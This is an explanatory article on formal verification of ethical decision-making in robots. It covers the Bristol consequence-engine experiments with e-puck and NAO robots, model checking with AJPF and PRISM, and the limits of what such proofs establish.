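# Formal verification of ethical choices in robots that simulate outcomes before acting

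## What does it mean to prove that a robot chooses the least harmful action?

In formal verification of ethical choices, researchers write the part of a robot that decides between actions as a small, explicit program, then prove mathematically that the program always obeys a stated ethical rule. Most of this work comes from groups in Liverpool, Manchester and Bristol, and it often uses the same scenario. A person is walking towards a hole in the ground while a robot nearby is on its way somewhere else. The robot can carry on, or it can move into the person's path, which risks a collision but may make the person turn aside. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) gives example scores of 0 for anyone who stays safe, 4 for anyone in a collision and 10 for anyone who falls in. The robot simulates each action before it moves and picks one with the lowest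 predicted score for the person.

Suppose the robot moves into the person's way. An onlooker might conclude that it prevented harm, but an engineer could tell from its logs only that it took the action its own simulation rated least harmful. A critic might accept both claims and still doubt that 4 and 10 are the right scores for a collision and a fall. These three claims are about the world, the program and the rules, and any of them can be true while the others are false. The person may dodge the robot and fall in anyway, even though the program chose correctly. A robot with no ethical program may block the person by luck. And if a programmer swaps the two scores, the robot will keep its distance and let the person fall, because that action now has the lowest score.

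The proofs establish that, in every situation the model includes, the program selects an action that is best according to its own predictions and scores. *Formal Raising* (2026), a paper on building ethical properties into AI systems, rightly qualifies its claim by saying that the agent selects the most ethical plan available "according to a specified policy". *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) adds that a program that meets a correct specification can still act unsafely if the robot has misread its surroundings or if an action's effect differs from the one modelled.

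### The parts of the robot

The robot's *consequence engine* simulates each action open to the robot, scores the predicted outcomes and filters the actions by those scores. It bases its predictions on a *world model*, the robot's internal representation of itself, its surroundings and other agents. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and colleagues built a consequence engine and tested it with small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for people. Dennis and colleagues later rewrote that engine for verification.

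A consequence engine is one way to build an *ethical layer*, a separate part of a robot's controller that compares proposed actions against ethical rules before the robot carries one out. In the Bristol robots, the ethical scoring was closely mixed with choosing a route to the goal. Dennis and colleagues separated the two, so that the ethical component first narrows the list of actions and the robot then chooses from the rest using a simple distance measure. The ethical component is then a small program with one job, which is far easier to check than a whole controller.

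Many of the verified programs are *BDI agents*, which decide by explicit rules over their beliefs, desires and intentions. Here, a belief is an entry in the program's memory, such as "obstacle ahead", and it may be incomplete or wrong. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal the program is pursuing now. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives an everyday example of a rule. If the agent has the goal of eating, and believes it has money but no food, it takes on the goal of getting to the shop, buys food, takes on the goal of getting home, eats, and adds the belief that it has eaten.

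Such agents suit exhaustive checking because they rarely work from raw sensor values. Other software turns a distance reading into a yes/no belief about whether the obstacle is within a threshold. A computer can check every combination of a handful of such beliefs, whereas it could not check the endless possible states of the physical world.

### Checking a toy agent

*Model checking* automatically searches every state that a system's model can reach to test whether a property always holds. A *property* is a precise statement in logic about what the system should do. *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, a later keynote paper by Dennis that shares its title with the 2013 article, uses an example agent small enough to check by hand. The agent's two plans are to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and to follow a path if it believes there is one. The property to check is that if the agent believes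 there is an obstacle, it will try to stop.

Two yes/no beliefs make four possible inputs. When both beliefs are true, the plans conflict, so the programmer has to give one plan priority.

| What the agent believes | Stop plan first | Path plan first |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle, no path | No plan applies | No plan applies |
| Obstacle, no path | Stops | Stops |
| No obstacle, path | Follows the path | Follows the path |
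| Obstacle and path | Stops | Follows the path (property fails) |

With the stop plan first, the search checks all four rows and finds no violation, which is a proof because there are no other rows. With the path plan first, the search reaches the bottom row, finds the agent following a path when it believes there is an obstacle, and returns that row as a *counterexample*. Testing the faulty agent with only an obstacle, and then with only a path, would not have revealed the mistake. According to Dennis, mistakes of this kind, where the programmer got the priorities wrong for events that coincide, are typical of what the method catches.

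Real agents keep running while their inputs change, so a property has to cover whole runs. *Temporal logic* provides two operators for this: "always", written □, means that a statement holds at every moment of a run, and "eventually", written ◇, means that it holds now or at some later moment. These match a standard division of requirements into safety and liveness. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes safety as "something bad never happens" and liveness as "something good will eventually happen".

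A finite search can settle a claim about "eventually", even though a run can go on forever. *Verifiable Autonomy*, a set of tutorial slides by Fisher and Dennis, shows how with a small program. The program picks a number x from 1 to 4 at random. As long as x is not 2, it adds 1 if x is too small and subtracts 1 if x is too big. The property to prove is that x is eventually 2, written ◇(x = 2). The model checker looks for a run in which x is never 2. All four possible runs (2; 1, 2; 3, 2; 4, 3, 2) reach 2, so the property holds. If the subtraction is removed, a run that starts with x at 3 stays at 3, and the program returns to a state it has already been in. The property then fails, because the program can repeat this loop forever without x ever being 2.

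The last operator is B, for belief. B(r, p) means that robot r believes p, or more exactly that p is among the beliefs stored in r's program. The toy agent's property, written out in full, is then:

□( B(agent, obstacle) → ◇ A(agent, stop) )

Here A(agent, stop) means that the agent's last action was to stop. B restricts a property to what the agent believes. For example, Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a robot that searches for earthquake survivors. They verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found a person or that the area is empty. This property still holds if a survivor is buried where the sensors cannot reach. Without B, it would be a claim about what is under the rubble, which no analysis of the program alone could prove.

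### Stating "least harmful" in logic

Fisher and Dennis put the ethical version in words. If the chosen action violates some ethical concern, then every other available action violates a concern at least as severe. For the robot near the hole, with only two actions and only falls to worry about, half of that property comes out as follows, where *ce* is the consequence engine:

□( B(ce, selected(carry_on)) ∧ B(ce, outcome(carry_on, person_in_hole)) → B(ce, outcome(step_in, person_in_hole)) )

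One half of the formula means that whenever the engine has selected "carry on" and predicts that carrying on ends with the person in the hole, it also predicts that stepping in ends the same way. The other half swaps the two actions. Every term is inside a B, so the terms describe the engine's predictions and its selection, and none describes the actual hole or the actual person.

When there is more than one kind of harm, an ordering is needed to define "at least as severe". Fisher and Dennis give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is bound to crash but has enough control to choose between a school, a field full of animals and a road. Their ordering puts people before animals and animals before property. This is a *priority ordering*, in which a lower concern counts only when the options tie on every higher one, so no amount of property damage can outweigh harm to a person. The designers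 supply the ordering before model checking begins, and the proof assumes it.

### The tool: AJPF and MCAPL

Most of the research relies on one model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). It is part of the MCAPL (Model-Checking Agent Programming Languages) framework, which Dennis (2018) describes as a suite of tools for building interpreters for agent languages and verifying programs written in them. The main language is Gwendolen, made for BDI agents. The MCAPL Project also distributes a variant called Ethical Gwendolen and a ready-made ethical layer called the "Declarative Ethical Governor". AJPF can also check a consequence engine that is not a BDI agent. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt theirs as a simple language inside the same toolkit, which let AJPF inspect its predictions and selections as beliefs.

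Many model checkers need somebody to draw up a simplified model first, but AJPF works on the program itself. It extends Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs, which runs the code on a modified virtual machine. The machine records every point at which the run could have gone another way, and can back up and take the other branch. A second process checks each run for the pattern that would violate the property. If the pattern turns up, AJPF returns that run as the counterexample. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) point out in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* that AJPF checks the code the agent will run in operation, so nobody has to show separately that a model matches the program. But AJPF is slower than tools that check abstract models. Fisher and Dennis put its running times at minutes and hours, where those tools took seconds.

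AJPF can only explore Java code, and a robot's sensors, motors and surroundings are not Java code. The researchers therefore replace them with a *verification environment*, which feeds the agent every combination of inputs allowed during the proof. In the simplest kind, any set of beliefs may arrive at any moment, in any order. This requires very few assumptions about the world, but it makes the search grow quickly, a problem called *state explosion*. With n yes/no beliefs, there are 2ⁿ combinations at each step, and each one opens a new branch of the search.

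Dennis gives figures for a cruise control agent with four such beliefs: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. That makes sixteen combinations per step. Assuming that nobody presses both pedals at once removes four of them. A verification environment that leaves out supposedly impossible inputs is called a *constrained environment*. The pedal assumption and a second one, that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, cut the search from 4,906 states to 1,677 and the time from about 32 minutes to about 8. The proof then holds only for drivers who behave as assumed. To address this, Dennis adds a *runtime monitor*, a program that watches the running system and reports when an assumption behind the proof is violated.

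The method is still in use. Farrell and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of thirty specialists, list program model checking among the techniques for a robot that inspects nuclear facilities. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, describe the AJPF work on that application. Ordinary, unverified navigation software drives a four-wheeled robot, and a separate Gwendolen agent can override it. The agent has a single plan: when it believes that an obstacle is too close (within 5 cm), it sends a stop command and adds the belief "stopped". With AJPF they verified this property:

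□( B(agent, too_close) → ◇ B(agent, stopped) )

This example is an emergency stop, not a choice between harms, but it uses the same tool and the same sort of property, and it shows how much depends on the wording. The written requirement was that the robot stop "immediately". AJPF cannot express deadlines, so the property says "eventually" instead. The agent also adds the belief "stopped" itself as soon as it sends the command, so the property would hold even if the wheels were still turning. Finally, any "if … then" property holds trivially when the "if" part never happens. The verification environment that Benjumea and colleagues print generates "stopped" at random but never "too close". Unless "too close" comes from code they do not print, AJPF never had to run the plan.

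### Proof and testing, verification and validation

A test runs the system on cases that somebody picked, while a proof by model checking covers every case in the model, including ones nobody thought of, like the bottom row of the toy agent's table. Farrell and colleagues list "how many tests are enough" among the field's open questions, and that question doesn't arise for a completed proof. But tests can involve the real machine, and a proof about a model does not cover slipping wheels or a dirty lens. The difference between what a simulation predicts and what happens in the world is called the *reality gap*, and it is why these researchers nearly always test as well. Benjumea and colleagues gathered evidence about the physical robot, which the AJPF result did not provide, by moving cones and barrels around in front of it while it was driving. It stopped every time an obstacle came within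 the threshold.

*Verification* means checking that a system meets its specification, while *validation* means checking that the specification is the right one. Usage varies, and Benjumea and colleagues apply "validation" to all their testing in simulation and in the laboratory. They also raise a validation problem in the strict sense, which is that stopping is not always safe because the robot may stop next to a hazard. An agent that always satisfies "stop when too close" can therefore still leave the robot somewhere dangerous, and fixing this requires a better specification.

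Validating an ethical rule is harder, since no laboratory trial will show that a ranking of harms is mistaken. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), a paper on ethical decision-making models, describes a proposed "ethical Turing test" in which a machine and an ethicist face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's. The result will depend on which ethicist and which dilemmas the testers pick. Some comparison with human judgement is still needed outside the proof, because AJPF would verify the robot with the swapped scores, which lets people fall to avoid bumping into them, just as it would verify the original.

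## How does a robot simulate outcomes and choose among them?

The scores of 0, 4 and 10 come from a design that Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu published in 2014. Their consequence engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. If the engine is switched off, the robot still works but no longer tests actions before taking them.

### One turn of the loop

While it is on, the engine repeats the same steps:

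1. An overhead tracking system supplies the current positions of the robot and the other agents, and the engine sets up its simulation to match.
2. The engine lists the actions open to the robot. For a small wheeled robot, these are points on the floor that it could drive to.
3. It simulates each action in turn, with the other agents moving at the same time. A copy of the robot's own controller steers the simulated robot.
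4. It scores the predicted outcome for every agent.
5. It filters the actions by those scores, and the controller carries out one that remains.
6. Half a second later it starts again from the new positions.

*From robot swarms to ethical robots*, a set of lecture slides (Winfield, 2015), reports that the engine tested 30 actions and simulated each one 10 seconds ahead, in which time the robot covers about 0.7 metres. The simulator, an open-source program named Stage, ran roughly 600 times faster than real time, so the 300 seconds of simulated time took about half a second, the full cycle time. Testing more actions or looking further ahead would have slowed the loop down. *Experiments in artificial culture* (Winfield and Blackmore, 2022) gives the same number of actions, look-ahead and cycle time as typical of the Bristol experiments.

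To stay within that budget, the engine simulates each action as though the robot will stick to it for the whole 10 seconds, although the robot actually reconsiders twenty times in that period. Simulating every possible change of plan would mean 30²⁰ sequences, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. Blum, Winfield and Hafner used the same kind of engine to steer a robot down a corridor full of other moving robots (*Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, 2018). They accept this simplification because searching the full tree of choices is impractical. The simplification matters when two people need help at once.

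### From scores to an action

In Winfield's slides, the robot is driving towards the hole and has four possible actions. A person to its right is also walking towards the hole.

| Robot's action | Score for the robot | Score for the person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 | Robot and person collide |
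| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |

The 2014 design filters these with an if-then rule. If every action leaves the person equally safe, the engine passes on all the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it passes on only the action or actions with the lowest score for the person. Here the person's scores differ, so the engine passes on only "turn right", even though this leads to a collision that the robot could have avoided by standing still. When the person is nowhere near the hole or the robot, all the person's scores are 0, so the engine selects only for the robot's safety. It does the same when the person is so close to the edge that no action can help, because all four scores are then 10.

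Under this rule, only the order of the scores matters, so scoring a collision 1 and a fall 2 would produce the same behaviour.

According to Dennis and colleagues, the Bristol program that ran on the robots themselves instead gave each action a single score, a weighted sum of how close the action took the robot to its goal, whether it endangered the robot, whether it endangered a "human", and how close it brought the robot to the "humans". The robot then took the action with the highest score.

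When a robot adds points for progress and subtracts points for harm, the size of the penalty determines whether progress can outweigh harm. Suppose an action can earn up to 10 points for progress towards the goal and loses 8 if it lets a person fall. The robot may then drive on and let the person fall, because the points for progress can exceed the penalty. If the penalty is 1,000 points, progress can never outweigh it, and the robot behaves as it would under the if-then rule. The Bristol team chose weights that had this effect. In the corridor experiment, Blum and colleagues suggest that the penalty for a dangerous action should typically be 100 times the most that any action can earn for doing the robot's task.

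A weighted sum can reproduce a strict ranking of harms only while the weights stay far enough apart. An engineer who rescales the reward for progress, or adds a new term, could undo the ranking without changing anything labelled "ethics". The if-then rule doesn't have this weakness, and the version that Dennis and colleagues later model-checked is closer to the rule than to the sum.

### Trials with one "human" and with two

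The 2014 trials used e-pucks, miniature robots with two wheels and a ring of short-range proximity sensors. Winfield describes the trials in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014). The hole was virtual, a square marked on the arena floor, and the team gave the ethical robot its location. They placed the robot's goal so that the robot had to steer around the hole to reach it. A second e-puck stood in for the person. It had ordinary collision avoidance but no information about the hole, and it drove straight toward the hole.

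The rescue depends on the other robot's collision avoidance. The ethical robot cannot grab anyone or shout, so it drives into the other robot's path. The other robot turns aside to avoid a collision, and its new heading takes it clear of the hole.

The team first ran the ethical robot alone several times, and it passed close to the corner of the hole and reached its goal. They then added a second robot as a stand-in for a person. The ethical robot started toward its goal, but when its simulations showed the stand-in heading into the hole, it drove across to intercept it, then continued to the goal. It succeeded in every run. This is good evidence that the loop works on physical robots, with real motors and noise. It is much weaker evidence that the loop would work with people, because the stand-in was programmed to react to an obstacle in exactly the way the rescue required.

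Winfield writes that the result felt too thin for a paper, so the team added a third e-puck to stand in for a second person in danger. They gave the ethical robot no rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide such a rule, and partly because they wanted to see how a balanced dilemma would affect it. They arranged the start so that the robot would notice both stand-ins at about the same time.

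| Result over 33 runs | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rescued both | 3 | 9% |
| Rescued one | 16 | 48% |
| Rescued neither | 14 | 42% |

The robot rescued at least one stand-in in 19 of the 33 runs, or about 58%. In the three double rescues, it happened to deal with the first stand-in very quickly and had just enough time to reach the second. In the other 14 runs it rescued neither, although it had time to rescue one. Videos of these runs showed what Winfield calls dithering, in which the robot started towards one stand-in, turned almost at once towards the other, and lost so much time that both fell in.

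### How the best action at every moment can save nobody

The robot dithers because it keeps reconsidering its choice using predictions that are slightly too optimistic. A tie alone does no harm, because a robot that picks either person at random and sticks with that choice will save one.

In an invented example, Ann and Ben are each 10 seconds from a hole, on opposite sides of a robot that needs 7 seconds to reach either of them. The robot reconsiders its choice once a second. It takes 2 seconds to turn round, but its simulator treats turning as instantaneous.

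| Seconds elapsed | Seconds until both fall | Predicted time to reach Ann | Predicted time to reach Ben | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 7 | Heads for Ann |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 8 | Starts turning towards Ben |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 8 | Keeps turning |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 8 | Starts turning back towards Ann |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | Keeps turning |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | Can reach neither |

After one second, the robot still predicts that it could save either person, and a small fluctuation in the tracking data is enough to make it choose Ben. Once it has turned towards him, it can reach only Ann, so it turns back. By the time it faces her again, it cannot reach her either. In every row but the last, the robot picks an action that it predicts will save one person, and no other action on its list does better. The property "the robot always selects an action with the least predicted harm" would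 hold throughout.

If the simulator had counted the time needed to turn, it would have put Ben 10 seconds away when the robot first switched targets. Only 9 seconds remained, so the robot would have continued to Ann. A robot with exact predictions, whose scores depended only on how many people it saved, could never lose a rescue this way, because it could always stay on course and complete the rescue it had already predicted. So in the 14 failed runs, either the predictions were inexact or the scores depended on something else, or both. Possible causes include turning time, noisy positions, and the terms in the weighted sum that have nothing to do with whether anyone falls.

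*Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) attributes the dithering partly to the engine, which ran continuously and perhaps chose a new action on each cycle, making the robot "pathologically indecisive". Reconsidering also lets the robot respond when a person changes direction, so turning it off would be a poor fix. Making the robot switch only when the new option is clearly better is more promising, and the next Bristol robot had a rule of that kind.

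### Fewer options on a humanoid robot

*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a successor that handles simulation and scoring in an ethical layer. It ran on the NAO, a small humanoid robot that can walk, speak and recognise speech. Two small tables marked locations A and B in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres, and the experimenters declared one location dangerous. A second NAO played the person, who could tell the robot aloud to go to A or B.

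The NAO considered at most five locations, whereas the e-puck engine had tested every point on a grid covering its surroundings. The NAO first guessed which table the person was heading for by checking which lay closest to the direction of their gaze, then drew a straight line from the person to that table. Its options were the two tables and three evenly spaced points along the line, where it might step into the person's way. It dropped any option it could not reach before the person did, and it considered only the tables if the person was standing still.

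Vanderelst and Winfield justify the short list partly by speed, since the layer ran only about once a second, and partly by research suggesting that people weigh no more than two or three strategies at a time. As a result, the layer can identify only the least harmful of five options. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, note that the controller was already doing some of the ethical reasoning by supplying suitable options. Standing halfway along a stranger's path would seem useful only to someone who already had a rescue in mind. A robot with only these five options also cannot call out a warning, even if that is the best response. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, an earlier version of the work, proposed having the layer request more options when none scores well, but they did not use this remedy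 in these experiments.

For each option, the simulator moved both robots along straight lines at their estimated speeds and stopped them if they came within half a metre of each other. It then turned the person's final distance *d* from the dangerous table, in metres, into a safety value between 0 and 1:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A person who ends up at the table gets a safety value of about 0.08, one who stops 25 centimetres short gets 0.5, and one who stops half a metre short gets about 0.92. The robot's own safety is calculated the same way. If an option leaves the person's safety at 0.75 or below, which means within about 36 centimetres of the table, the option's score is just that value. Above 0.75, the score depends on the robot's own safety and on whether it follows its orders. The scoring was meant to reproduce Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a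 robot protects people first, obeys orders second and protects itself last.

Vanderelst and Winfield tested that ranking in four experiments and plotted five trials of each.

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Robot heading for the dangerous table, person standing still | Went to the safe table |
| The same, but the person orders it to the dangerous table | Obeyed |
| Person walking to the dangerous table, robot heading for the other one | Blocked the person, then went on its way |
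| The same, but with an order to go to the other table | Blocked the person first, then obeyed |

As a control for the last case, the earlier version of the paper describes a setup in which the person's destination was safe and the robot's was dangerous. The robot did not intervene and went where it was told, so it disobeyed only when someone was at risk.

The robot made the right choice in each situation, but the experimenters had made interception easier by letting it walk at 0.08 metres per second and the person at only 0.03. The scoring formula is also less strict than Asimov's ranking. Suppose nobody has given an order, and one option leaves the person about a third of a metre from the danger, for a score of 0.7. Another option keeps the person entirely safe but puts the robot at the dangerous table, and the formula as printed gives that option at most 0.08. The robot would choose the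 first option, which leaves the person in more danger, and the twenty successful trials do not rule out this flaw.

To prevent needless switching, the NAO's layer overrode the robot's current course only if the best option scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best. When Winfield's group later ran the same code with two people in danger, the robot still set off towards one and then switched to the other in three trials out of five. The steepness of the safety curve may be part of the reason. Near the middle of the curve, a shift of 11 centimetres in a predicted stopping point changes the score by 0.25, which is enough to clear the margin. A later NAO controller replaced this arithmetic with explicit rules that researchers could verify.

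### What the simulators assumed about people

Both Bristol robots predicted people's movements with what roboticists call a ballistic model, which assumes that a person keeps going in the same direction at the same speed until something gets in the way. The NAO also guessed which table the person was looking at. A second NAO played the person and made this easy by turning its head towards its destination. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, who built the later controller, describe such assumptions as a "crude form of theory of mind" in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*.

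Blum and colleagues defend the model as a fair picture of pedestrians absorbed in their smartphones, but it works badly for people who are looking where they are going. In what Winfield calls the pedestrian experiment, two robots, each with a consequence engine, approached each other head-on, and each predicted that the other would keep going straight. In four runs out of five, they passed without trouble. In the fifth, they turned into each other's way at the same moment and kept sidestepping, as pedestrians sometimes do. Both predicted wrongly because the other robot was also making predictions.

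The simulated person is also unaware of the danger, so the robot will step in front of someone who has seen the hole and is about to walk round it. In some later experiments, the robot could call out "danger!" first. If the person replied "ok, understood", the robot reclassified them from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and left them alone.

A more serious assumption is that people give way to the robot. The simulated e-puck turns aside when the robot blocks it, and the simulated NAO stops half a metre short. Without this assumption, the simulation would never predict a rescue, because the robot can only keep people out of the hole by blocking them.

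## What was proved about the consequence engine?

Even if a simulator predicted people's movements perfectly, a mistake in the program that reads its scores could make the robot choose the wrong action. In January 2015, at the first International Workshop on AI and Ethics in Austin, Texas, Dennis and colleagues presented an attempt to rule out such mistakes in the Bristol engine. Ten years later, *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* included the engine in a short list of ethical machines that their builders had also formally evaluated.

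So that AJPF could check the engine, the team rewrote the original Python program in Java, along with a small simulated world for it to act in. According to Dennis and colleagues, the whole prototype took less than a week. Dennis's open log of the work, *Developing an Ethical Consequence Engine* (Verifiable Autonomy, 2014), contains daily notes, code changes and raw output. One entry suggests that a probability in the published paper is the wrong way round.

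### Two rules and a filter

The rewritten engine starts with a list of the actions open to the robot, a ranking of types of agent (here, people above robots), and a table that gives each outcome a severity. It then applies two rules.

The rule *Model Applicable Actions* runs the simulator once for each action and attaches the predicted outcomes to that action. Each outcome is a pair, such as ⟨human, hole⟩ or ⟨robot, collision⟩, that names the type of agent and what happens to it.

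The rule *Evaluating Outcomes* filters the list. For a type of agent *h* and an action *a*, it adds up the severities of everything that the simulator predicts for agents of that type:

harm(h, a) = sum of the severities of all outcomes predicted for h under a

It then keeps only the actions with the lowest total. If A is a set of actions, then

keep(h, A) = { a ∈ A : harm(h, a) ≤ harm(h, a′) for every a′ ∈ A }

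The engine applies this filter for people, then applies it again for robots to whatever remains:

selected = keep(robot, keep(human, A))

If several actions remain after both passes, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal. Dennis and Fisher describe the change from the Bristol program as a move from metrics, such as closeness to danger, to logical reasoning about how severe an outcome is and who suffers it.

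As an example, we can change one of the four actions that *Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015) uses to introduce the hole scenario. In the changed version, if the robot drives straight ahead, it bumps into the person and turns them aside, but then falls into the hole itself. The robot's total for that action is 14, with 4 for the collision and 10 for the fall.

| Action | Total for the person | Total for the robot | What the filter does |
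|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 10 | 0 | Drops it in the pass for people |
| Go straight ahead | 4 | 14 | Drops it in the pass for robots |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 | Selects it |
| Stand still | 10 | 0 | Drops it in the pass for people |

The if-then rule of 2014 handles this case worse. Because the person's scores differ, it keeps every action with the lowest score for the person, here both "straight ahead" and "turn right". If the goal lies straight ahead, the robot then drives into the hole, which helps no one. An early version of the rewritten engine had a similar fault. Dennis's log entry for 30 September 2014 describes the correction, which was to have the engine go on to find the best action for every type of agent, even though some types have priority.

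A day later, the engine began summing scores across people. Until then, it had scored each action only by the worst outcome for any one person. If two people were about to fall and the robot could reach only one, every action scored 10 because someone would fall regardless, so the engine had no basis for preferring the rescue. With sums, saving nobody scores 20 and blocking one person scores 14, so the engine selects the rescue. Summing was an improvement, but it introduced a flaw that neither of the team's two checks could reveal.

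### The robot on a grid

For their first check, Dennis and colleagues used the engine to control a robot on a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two people start in a column along one side, and the robot's goal is on the opposite side of the hole. At each time step, each person has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole, unless the robot collides with them. The robot can move in a straight line to any square in a single step.

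The simulator predicts the outcome of a move by working out which squares the line crosses. If the line crosses the hole, the robot falls in, and if it crosses a person's square, the robot and the person collide. The simulator also predicts that a person next to the hole will fall in, although that person has only an even chance of taking the last step. The engine therefore treats a possible fall as certain, which is a sensible bias for a robot meant to protect people.

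AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal, but could not prove that the people never fall into the hole, because in some runs one of them does. The robot cannot drive straight to its goal, so it always begins by moving to a far corner, the closest square to the goal that it can reach safely. If the second person has meanwhile stepped up to the hole, the hole lies between that person and the robot, and the robot cannot reach them in a straight line without falling in first.

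The team then looked for a weaker property that would still say something about the engine. They had the simulated world give the robot two extra beliefs, which did not affect its behaviour: whether each person was in danger, and whether there was a safe path to them. For the first person, the property reads:

□( B(robot, danger(person_1)) ∧ B(robot, path_to(person_1)) → □ ¬B(robot, in_hole(person_1)) )

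AJPF proved that if the robot ever believes that this person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never believe that they have fallen in. It proved the same for the second person. The robot's beliefs come directly from the simulated world, so they are true on the grid, and the result also covers what happens to the people.

Both versions hold, which is a little surprising. If both people were in danger at once, with a safe path to each, the robot could save only one, and the property would fail for the other. Dennis and colleagues point out that this situation never comes up. The robot cannot tell that anyone is in danger until that person has moved at least once, and by then the robot has gone to the corner. Whenever both people are in danger, the second is on the far side of the hole, so the "safe path" condition is false and the property holds automatically. The team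 says the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random between equally good first moves. The proof is sound, but it does not cover the dilemma between two people that made the e-puck trials interesting. That dilemma is absent only because of where everyone starts and how the robot breaks ties.

### How often somebody falls

AJPF can establish that a fall is possible but not how likely it is, so the team also used PRISM, a model checker for systems that involve chance. *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, by Dennis, Fisher and Webster, explains how to connect the two tools. As AJPF runs a program, it numbers each state it reaches and records which states can follow it and which statements of interest are true in it. AJPF can export the resulting graph to PRISM, which then combines the probabilities along every route. Building the graph is the slow part, because AJPF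 has to execute the Java code to find each new state. The graph for the grid had only 58 states and 72 transitions, and PRISM took at most a few thousandths of a second to answer each question about it.

The log contains the output from before and after the change to summed severities.

| Probability that ... | Judging by worst outcome | Judging by sum |
|---|---|---|
| The robot reaches its goal | 1 | 1 |
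| Person 1 falls in | 0.125 | 0 |
| Person 2 never falls in | 0.71875 | 0.71875 |
| Both fall in | 0.0625 | 0 |

The robot let the first person fall in one run out of eight when it judged by the worst outcome, but never when it judged by the sum. This is direct evidence that the change mattered, and the published paper does not include it.

Dennis and colleagues write that the second person falls into the hole with probability 0.71875, and they explain why the chance is so high. In Verifiable Autonomy's log, however, 0.71875 is the probability that the second person is *never* in the hole, which makes the chance of a fall 0.28125, or 9 in 32. The two figures match to five decimal places, so the paper's sentence is almost certainly a mistake. Dennis also notes a bug in the export, which gave final states the labels of the states before them, and a workaround that involved adding the options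 in a particular order. Both are reasons for some caution about the exact values, whichever reading is correct.

On the corrected reading, at least one person stays out of the hole in every run, and both do in about 72% of runs. The physical robot did far worse, rescuing both stand-ins in only 3 of 33 runs (Winfield, 2014, *Towards an Ethical Robot*). Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crudeness of the grid, on which the robot can reach any square in one step. Because the robot finishes every move before it reconsiders, it cannot change its mind partway. The people also move differently. In the arena, the stand-ins drove steadily towards the hole, and small differences in their starting time and direction determined who survived. On the grid, a coin toss decides whether a person moves at all, so some of the survivors may have been slow to set off. The 72% figure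 therefore applies only to the grid and does not predict how e-pucks would perform.

### The engine on its own

Because the grid results depended heavily on the layout, the team next checked the engine without any particular world, giving it every combination of inputs. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) had described this method in detail. The same research group had already proved ethical properties of a program controlling an unmanned aircraft.

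The team first made the engine store the predicted outcomes of every action, and its final selection, as beliefs that AJPF could inspect. They then wrote a verification environment that offers the engine four abstract actions, named a₁ to a₄, which have no content beyond their predicted outcomes. There are four possible outcomes:

- a person in the hole
- the robot in the hole
- a collision for a person
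- a collision for the robot

Each action can have any subset of these four, from none to all. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possibilities for one action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for four actions, and AJPF explored all of them.

The team proved two properties that they print in the paper, and say they could prove similar ones for the other outcomes.

- *Person in the hole.* If the engine selects a₁ and predicts that a₁ ends with a person in the hole, then it predicts a person in the hole for each of the other three actions too.
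- *Robot in the hole.* If the engine selects a₁ and predicts that a₁ ends with the robot in the hole, then for each of the other actions it predicts a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, or a collision for a person.

With severities of 4 and 10, both can be derived by hand in a few lines. The total for people under any action is 0, 4, 10 or 14. It is at least 10 if the action involves a fall and at most 4 if it does not. The engine selects a₁ only if no other action has a lower total for people. So if a₁ involves a fall, every other action totals at least 10 and therefore also involves a fall.

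For the robot, suppose the engine selects a₁, which puts the robot in the hole, although a₂ involves none of the three outcomes listed. The total for people is then 0 under a₂, so it must also be 0 under a₁, or the engine would have dropped a₁ in the pass for people. Both actions therefore reach the pass for robots. There, a₁ totals at least 10 and a₂ at most 4, since the worst a₂ can do to the robot is cause a collision. The engine therefore drops a₁, which contradicts the assumption.

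These arguments work for any number of actions, whereas the model checker covered exactly four. According to Dennis's log, checking a single property took almost two hours, or roughly nine combinations a second. At that rate, checking five actions would take more than thirty hours, and the 30 actions that the e-puck engine tested would give 16³⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁶.

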